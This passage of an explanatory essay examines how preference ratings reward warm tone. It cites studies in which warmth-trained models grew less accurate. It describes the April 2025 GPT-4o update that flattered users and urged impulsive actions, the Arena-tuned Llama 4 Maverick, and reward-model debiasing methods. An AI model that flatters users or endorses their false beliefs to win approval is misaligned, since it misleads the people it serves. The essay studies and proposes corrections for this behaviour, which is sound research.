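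The rewrites may also have changed more than style. GPT-4o softened a criticism when it wrote friendly versions for Cheng and colleagues, and it could have softened corrections here. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to 6% of the full set could be unfaithful (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is more than 200 responses. A model trained on those responses would have learned some of its evasiveness directly from the data.

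The researchers also ran a test that involved no training. They gave the original Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o the warmth instructions they had used for the rewrites, and asked the same questions. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when the user had suggested a wrong answer. Faulty rewrites can't explain these results, although the instructions still asked for validation, among other things.

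### What the study implies for ratings

People confirmed that the warm models sounded warmer and checked a sample of the grading, but the training didn't use human preferences. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of warmth makes models less accurate, but it isn't evidence that raters cause models to become warm. Ibrahim and colleagues say one possible reason warmth and error go together in language models is that raters reward warmth over correctness. Another is that people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and language models learn from what people write. The study doesn't test either explanation.

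Training on ratings could reduce accuracy by more or less than this. It could do less harm because raters who know the subject will mark down a wrong answer however kind it is, which would raise c in the example above. Imitating warm rewrites gave the models no separate reward for being right. But RLHF can also change a model much more than two passes through a few thousand rewrites, and it will reinforce whatever kind of warmth raters like best, which may include agreement.

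Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either would preserve both qualities. There is some reason for optimism, since a considerate chatbot can argue against people's political views and still be received better than a blunt one. But that chatbot was instructed to disagree, and a model that is only warm in general has no such instructions.

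It is also uncertain how far the results apply to commercial chatbots. Companies may use more elaborate training than the researchers did, and users may rarely combine sadness, a factual question and a false belief in one message. The training conversations were ordinary, though, and a companion app trained on more intimate conversations might do worse. The models all date from 2024, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in current models.

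### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

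The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

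OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, but a hypothetical example shows how adding a signal could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a sycophantic response 0.2 points lower than an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 25% of the total weight, the honest response still scores 0.05 higher overall. At 40%, the sycophantic response scores 0.04 higher. The difference is small, but training would now push the model towards sycophancy instead of honesty.

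Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

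In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A user who presses thumbs up has usually not yet found out whether the advice works. If the chatbot encourages someone to quit their job, they may love the reply that evening and regret quitting a month later, but the reward includes only the first reaction. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, because no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

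These documents show that OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs reactions, that users in the trial seemed to like the resulting model, and that the company then judged it too sycophantic. That isn't enough to establish that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says each change "may have played a part", and doesn't report retraining the model with only the thumbs signal removed.

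The documents also don't show that users were rewarding warmth. The updated model sounded supportive, but it also agreed with people and praised them, and in experiments approval raises ratings even in a plain tone. The episode is therefore much better evidence about sycophancy than about emotional tone. OpenAI could have learned more by having users compare equally supportive replies that did or did not endorse the user's plan.

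### The Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

Earlier the same month, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that an "experimental chat version" of its new model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. The version that developers could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when Arena later tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

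Arena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published the prompts, responses and votes from more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The responses were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that Meta had labelled the model as optimised for conversation and told The Verge it was experimenting with all kinds of versions.

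Length and formatting don't seem to explain the whole gap between second and 32nd place. The Decoder reports that the experimental version fell only to fifth when Arena adjusted for style. It also did worse when Arena added tone and emojis to the adjustment. The rest of its advantage could come from aspects of tone that the adjustment misses, or from better answers. Ranks are a poor measure of any of these effects, because a small change in score can move a model many places when scores are close.

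Selection among models may have contributed too. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 models on Arena before the Llama 4 release, and that Arena let some companies publish only their best result. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.) If a company tests 27 equally good models and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will, by luck, be about 20 points too high on average.

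The models would also have real differences in style, so a company that picks the winner selects for the style voters prefer. This is the same selection effect as in the best-of-16 example, applied to whole models instead of responses. A company that tried 27 personalities and kept the most popular one could end up with a warmer model without training any of them on ratings. It isn't publicly known whether Meta chose the experimental Maverick this way.

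In the Maverick case, a version customised for human preference ranked far above the standard one and wrote in a visibly different style. It is only an inference that warmth won the votes, because Meta didn't explain in its announcement how it trained the experimental version, and voters didn't compare that version's responses with neutral rewrites of the same content. Researchers could run that test using the published contests, which include the original prompts and both responses.

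## Ways to correct for emotional tone

Developers can correct for tone when they collect ratings, when they train a reward model on those ratings, or when they use the trained model's scores. Changing how people rate responses is usually the most expensive because it requires new ratings. Later corrections are cheaper, but they only work on features developers can identify and measure. Researchers designed most of these later corrections for length, formatting or sycophancy rather than tone.

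### Changing how people rate responses

A developer can ask raters for separate scores for accuracy and manner, then decide how much each should count. The weight on manner could be low for drug questions and high for messages about grief. A single overall score doesn't allow this, because nobody can tell how much of it came from tone. But the separate scores may not be independent. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, a warmer chatbot also got higher ratings for competence.

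Raters could also check the facts before scoring, or see a specialist's list of errors. Liao and Sundar's health experiment suggests making the check compulsory, since trust in the false answers fell only among people who clicked a button to check them. Participants read a single answer rather than choosing between two, so the result is only a rough guide to how raters would behave. Fact-checking should help most where raters would otherwise miss errors, since in the earlier best-of-16 example, selection made a model more accurate only if raters caught enough of them.

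Another option is to have a language model rewrite both responses in the same tone before the rater sees them. The rater then can't choose based on tone, although the rewriting may also change the substance. A reward model trained only on such pairs gets no comparisons between warm and neutral responses, so how it scores tone may depend on what it inherited from its base model. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that this inheritance isn't neutral.

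Rater training could include practice pairs in which a warm answer is wrong and a plain one is right, and explain why the plain one should be rated higher. Telling raters to ignore tone may not do much, since similar instructions work poorly on mock jurors. Raters may also believe they are ignoring tone when they aren't, so a developer could check by hiding pairs with the same content but different tones among the regular ones. A rater who ignores tone should call most of these pairs ties, or choose the warm version about half the time.

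Raters can also correct what a model infers from their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 899 people make 20 choices each, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw three preferences the system had inferred, such as a liking for emotional depth, and could confirm or remove them. For the dilemmas, these corrections improved predictions of the person's other choices by 4.5 percentage points. For the films, the corrections did not improve predictions. Participants still preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, so people's approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it is right.

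A rater comparing AI responses could use this method to say that a friendly tone shouldn't count in an answer about tax. The system identified "emotional resonance" as one of 15 dimensions on which AI responses differ, but Wojtowicz and colleagues tested corrections with people only on dilemmas and films. A rater would also have to notice that tone had influenced their choice before they could correct for it.

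### Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds artificial pairs of answers to the training data to teach a reward model not to favor a particular feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tried this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Only sycophancy concerns tone, and the answers rewritten to be sycophantic also differ from the originals in other ways. In one example, the rewritten answer praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise and is also much more enthusiastic than the original.

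The researchers first measured how far reward models differed from people. For each bias, they took 100 prompts and used double rewriting to produce two versions of a response, one with more of the feature and one with less. The sycophancy prompts all expressed an opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people compared each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

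Four public reward models disagreed with people's preferences in 39.4% of cases on average. The models chose the longer version 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the version with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. In the sycophancy comparisons, however, the models chose the more agreeable version somewhat less often than people did.

The researchers took existing pairs in which neither response showed the bias and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, leaving the preferred one unchanged. This added 500 training pairs with sycophancy in the rejected response, and 750 to 1,000 for each of the other biases.

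After retraining, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 points. Disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers call this overcorrection, because the models had already favoured agreeable responses less than people did. This is plausible, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −11 to +19 points, so there may have been no real change.

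The human preferences for sycophancy were also unusually noisy. The reported agreement rate of 74.1% implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about 22% of the pairs that had a majority, compared with the 25% expected if each rater had chosen between the two responses at random. Raters could declare a tie, which makes unanimity less likely, so their choices weren't necessarily random. But no reward model could agree closely with a majority that might have gone the other way with three different raters.

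If a developer used this method for warmth, the warm response would be the rejected one in every added pair. The reward model could then learn to lower scores for warmth instead of ignoring it. To correct for this, the developer could add the same warmth to some of the preferred responses, or include warm and neutral versions of the same response and label them as ties. The training loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible outcomes, and it is lowest when both versions have the same score.

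*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for automating the search for biases. The method generates explanations of a reward model's choices, keeps those that seem unrelated to a response's substantive quality, and adds the corresponding features to rejected responses. Developers don't have to guess what the biases are, but someone still has to decide whether warmth is unrelated to quality.

### Making scores uncorrelated with a feature

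Instead of adding data, a developer can change what the training procedure tries to achieve. A simple version adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = preference loss + μ · corr(r, t)²

Here r is the reward model's score, t measures the feature, such as warmth, and corr is the correlation between them across a set of responses. The constant μ sets how much accuracy in predicting raters' choices the developer will give up to reduce the correlation.

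Information-theoretic measures can also detect relationships that a correlation would miss. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) applies this approach to sycophancy. The researchers added a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset so that it became a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred response. They then tested reward models on responses that were flattering but wrong. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model was vulnerable to the phrase, particularly when much of the data contained it.

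Removing all correlation between score and warmth can penalize warm replies if they are better on average. Suppose quality and warmth each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and the score is quality + b × warmth. The covariance between score and warmth is then 0.3 + b, which is zero only when b is −0.3. With that value, if two replies are equally good but one is a standard deviation warmer, the warmer one would score 0.3 lower and win only 43% of the time. A developer could avoid this by removing the correlation only among replies of equal quality, but that requires a measure of quality that tone doesn't affect.

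*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces such correlations without retraining the reward model. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, h, and its final layer multiplies them by a list of weights, w, to get the score. BiasReducer changes only these weights.

It first trains a small network to detect seven features in h, namely length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The network learns from natural differences between responses and, for most features, from rewrites that increase or decrease the feature. BiasReducer then finds the direction C in which h tends to move as a feature increases, and reduces the weights along it:

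w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

The product w·C measures how strongly the score follows that direction, and λ sets the size of the edit. At λ = 1, the new score is uncorrelated with the network's measure of the feature. For each feature, the researchers choose the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

For a new set of responses, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't need data on which responses people preferred. One version makes a single edit, and a stronger version combines up to four. The table gives average accuracy across five reward models.

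| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Retrained with an existing method | BiasReducer, up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | Choosing the better response when its style is plainer | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | Choosing the response people preferred when the other is at least 30% longer | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | Resisting seven superficial features, including sycophancy and sentiment | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

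The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict is less impressive than it looks, because scores on that benchmark can't show whether a bias was removed or reversed. People preferred the shorter response in every pair, so a rule that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. The edited reward models scored about 50%, which is about what random guessing would score. RM-Bench-Hard has the same weakness, since a rule that always chose the plainer style would score 100%.

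Better evidence comes from using the edited scores in training. Liu and colleagues trained two language models against one of the reward models, with its original scores and with the edited ones, and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess the results. Editing lowered the sycophancy score from 0.08 to 0.04 for one model and from 0.11 to 0.03 for the other. The quality rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 for the first model and stayed about the same for the second.

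None of the seven features is warmth, and BiasReducer has no detector for sentiment, so any improvement on sentiment would have to come from edits to related features. Sentiment is one of the seven parts of JudgeBiasBench, but the 73.9% is an average over all of them. Even for the features BiasReducer does cover, the network's measures had an average correlation of only 0.55 with direct measures of the text, so an edit aimed at sycophancy may also remove something else.

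### Subtracting an estimated effect

A simpler correction is to adjust the reward model's scores without changing the model itself. A developer estimates how much warmth adds to a score, for instance by double rewriting, and subtracts that amount from the scores of warm responses.

Take the earlier question about combining a painkiller with a blood thinner. Suppose the reward model gives a warm but wrong answer 2.1 and a plain, correct one 1.9, and warmth adds an estimated 0.5 to a score. For the bereaved user who asked how to tell her children, suppose a warm reply scores 2.0 and a cold list of accurate facts scores 1.8.

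| Request | Warm reply | Plain reply | Warm reply after subtracting 0.5 | Higher score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug question | 2.1 (wrong) | 1.9 (correct) | 1.6 | Plain |
| Bereavement | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Plain |

The subtraction corrects the ranking for the drug question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the wrong answer wins falls from 55% to 43%. But the probability that the warm reply to the bereaved user wins falls just as much, even though warmth was part of the help there. Because the warm reply leads by 0.2 in both cases, any single amount large enough to reverse the first ranking would reverse the second too.

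*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects reward models at the point of use, for biases related to length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the wording of the prompt, bold text and exclamation marks. Only exclamation marks relate to tone, and they are a poor measure of warmth, since a kind reply to a bereaved person might have none.

A developer could instead subtract only the part of the effect that exceeds people's own preference. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (*CHARM*, 2026) do something similar for reward models that overrate the responses of particular language models. They shift the scores of those responses by a fixed amount, chosen so that the average win rate the reward model predicts matches the rate implied by Arena votes. They then relabel the pairs using the adjusted scores and retrain the reward model.

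The same calculation would work for tone. Suppose people choose the warm version of a reply 60% of the time, while the reward model's scores imply a rate of 71%. Those rates correspond to score differences of about 0.41 and 0.90, so the developer would subtract 0.49 from the warm version's score. This would make the reward model's preference for warmth match people's rather than remove it. It would also preserve any tone bias in the human choices. Arena votes, for example, seem to favour enthusiastic replies.

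Zhu and colleagues' results suggest checking that a reward model has an excess preference before correcting for it. After correction, benchmark accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points for the reward model with the largest initial mismatch with Arena votes, but fell by 0.3 points for the one with the smallest. These differences are small, but they fit the result for sycophancy in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where the reward models had no excess preference to remove.

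### Instructions and rubrics for AI judges

AI judges need some guidance about tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, three of them preferred the more agreeable version of a response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judges' instructions didn't mention agreement or tone. Repeating the test with an instruction to ignore both would show whether that is enough.

A rubric is more detailed than an instruction because the judge scores each quality separately. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scores a response on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers estimate starting weights from an AI model's rankings of responses, then change selected weights by hand.

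The rubric has separate items for feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft, so a developer can penalise both extremes. A single scale from harsh to soft would only let the developer push responses in one direction or the other. The judge must also recognise when an item doesn't apply, so that a factual answer doesn't lose points for lacking criticism nobody asked for.

Agreement with the user needs a different test, since a response may agree simply because the user is right. The judge compares the response with new ones that the model writes from the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance changes, the original response probably followed the opinion. Gaebler and colleagues found that their initial weights rewarded sycophancy. Penalising it made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training.

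They also adjusted the weights for political lean and for the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm, and found that changing one behaviour left the other largely intact. They didn't adjust warmth, which might be harder to isolate because an AI judge could also score a warm answer higher for accuracy. Lowering the weight on warmth would then leave part of its effect in the accuracy score.

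### When correction removes something of value

Most of these methods have been tested on sycophancy, the closest trait to warmth, but not on warmth itself. Arena's sentiment control does adjust for friendly tone, but it applies to a leaderboard rather than a reward model. Results for sycophancy may be a poor guide to warmth, because a reply can lose a lot of value without its kindness but usually loses little without flattery.

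The main objection to correcting for tone is that people may prefer warm replies because those replies serve them better. A developer who removes this preference is overruling users on something they may understand better. A bereaved user, for example, can judge whether a reply was considerate. The developer may also not notice that a correction has gone too far, since an excessive correction can improve scores on benchmarks like Arena-StyleConflict.

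A developer can adjust the tone penalty to the context. In the example above, the developer would subtract k × 0.5 from warm replies, with k set to 1 for the drug question and 0 for the bereaved user. The correct drug answer then wins by 1.9 to 1.6, and the warm reply to the bereaved user still wins by 2.0 to 1.8.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested context-dependent warmth in how models write, rather than in how reward models score. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply reduced its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm only about emotional matters gave the best result on those questions of the eight prompts they tried.

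They then trained three models on 15,870 conversations. In one version every reply was warm, and in another the tone depended on the subject. The table shows scores on a counselling test, in which GPT-4o judged the replies, and on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Higher is better on both.

| Model | Counselling: original | Counselling: always warm | Counselling: tone by context | Honesty: original | Honesty: always warm | Honesty: tone by context |
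|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.47 | 4.28 | 3.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.95 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.55 | 4.49 | 3.32 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Setting tone by context gave all three models their best honesty scores. But it also made all three worse at counselling than before training, even though they should have stayed warm in that setting, so this method can overcorrect too.

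The researchers tried again with 4,803 examples chosen to match the tasks in their tests. They used a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law, a firm one for sycophancy, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one for emotional support. They report that this improved both empathy and reliability on particular tasks. But the share of Llama's answers that weren't sycophantic rose only from 3.7% to 9.6%, and its score for writing code fell from 0.43 to 0.32.

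Shi and colleagues also dispute that warmth is the root cause of the errors Ibrahim and colleagues found. Training on the original conversations, with their tone unchanged, often damaged the models as much as training on warm versions. If the training data caused the errors, removing warmth wouldn't restore the lost accuracy. However, Ibrahim and colleagues trained their cold models on the same conversations as their warm ones, and the cold models mostly kept their accuracy, so the choice of conversations can't explain that difference. Both the conversations and the warmth may well cause errors, and how much each contributes may depend on the data.

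Sorting requests by subject won't settle the hardest cases, because a single value of k for each subject would treat upset users the same as people who ask the same questions calmly. The parent frightened by a child's fever is asking a medical question but may still need a kind reply. A sad user may ask a factual question, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did especially badly in that situation.

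A developer could count warmth only when comparing accurate answers. A warm but wrong answer about a drug would then lose to a correct one, a warm reply to a bereaved user would keep its full score, and a parent would get the kinder of two correct replies. This rule needs an accuracy score that tone doesn't influence, which is hard to get because human raters and AI judges may rate warm answers as more accurate.
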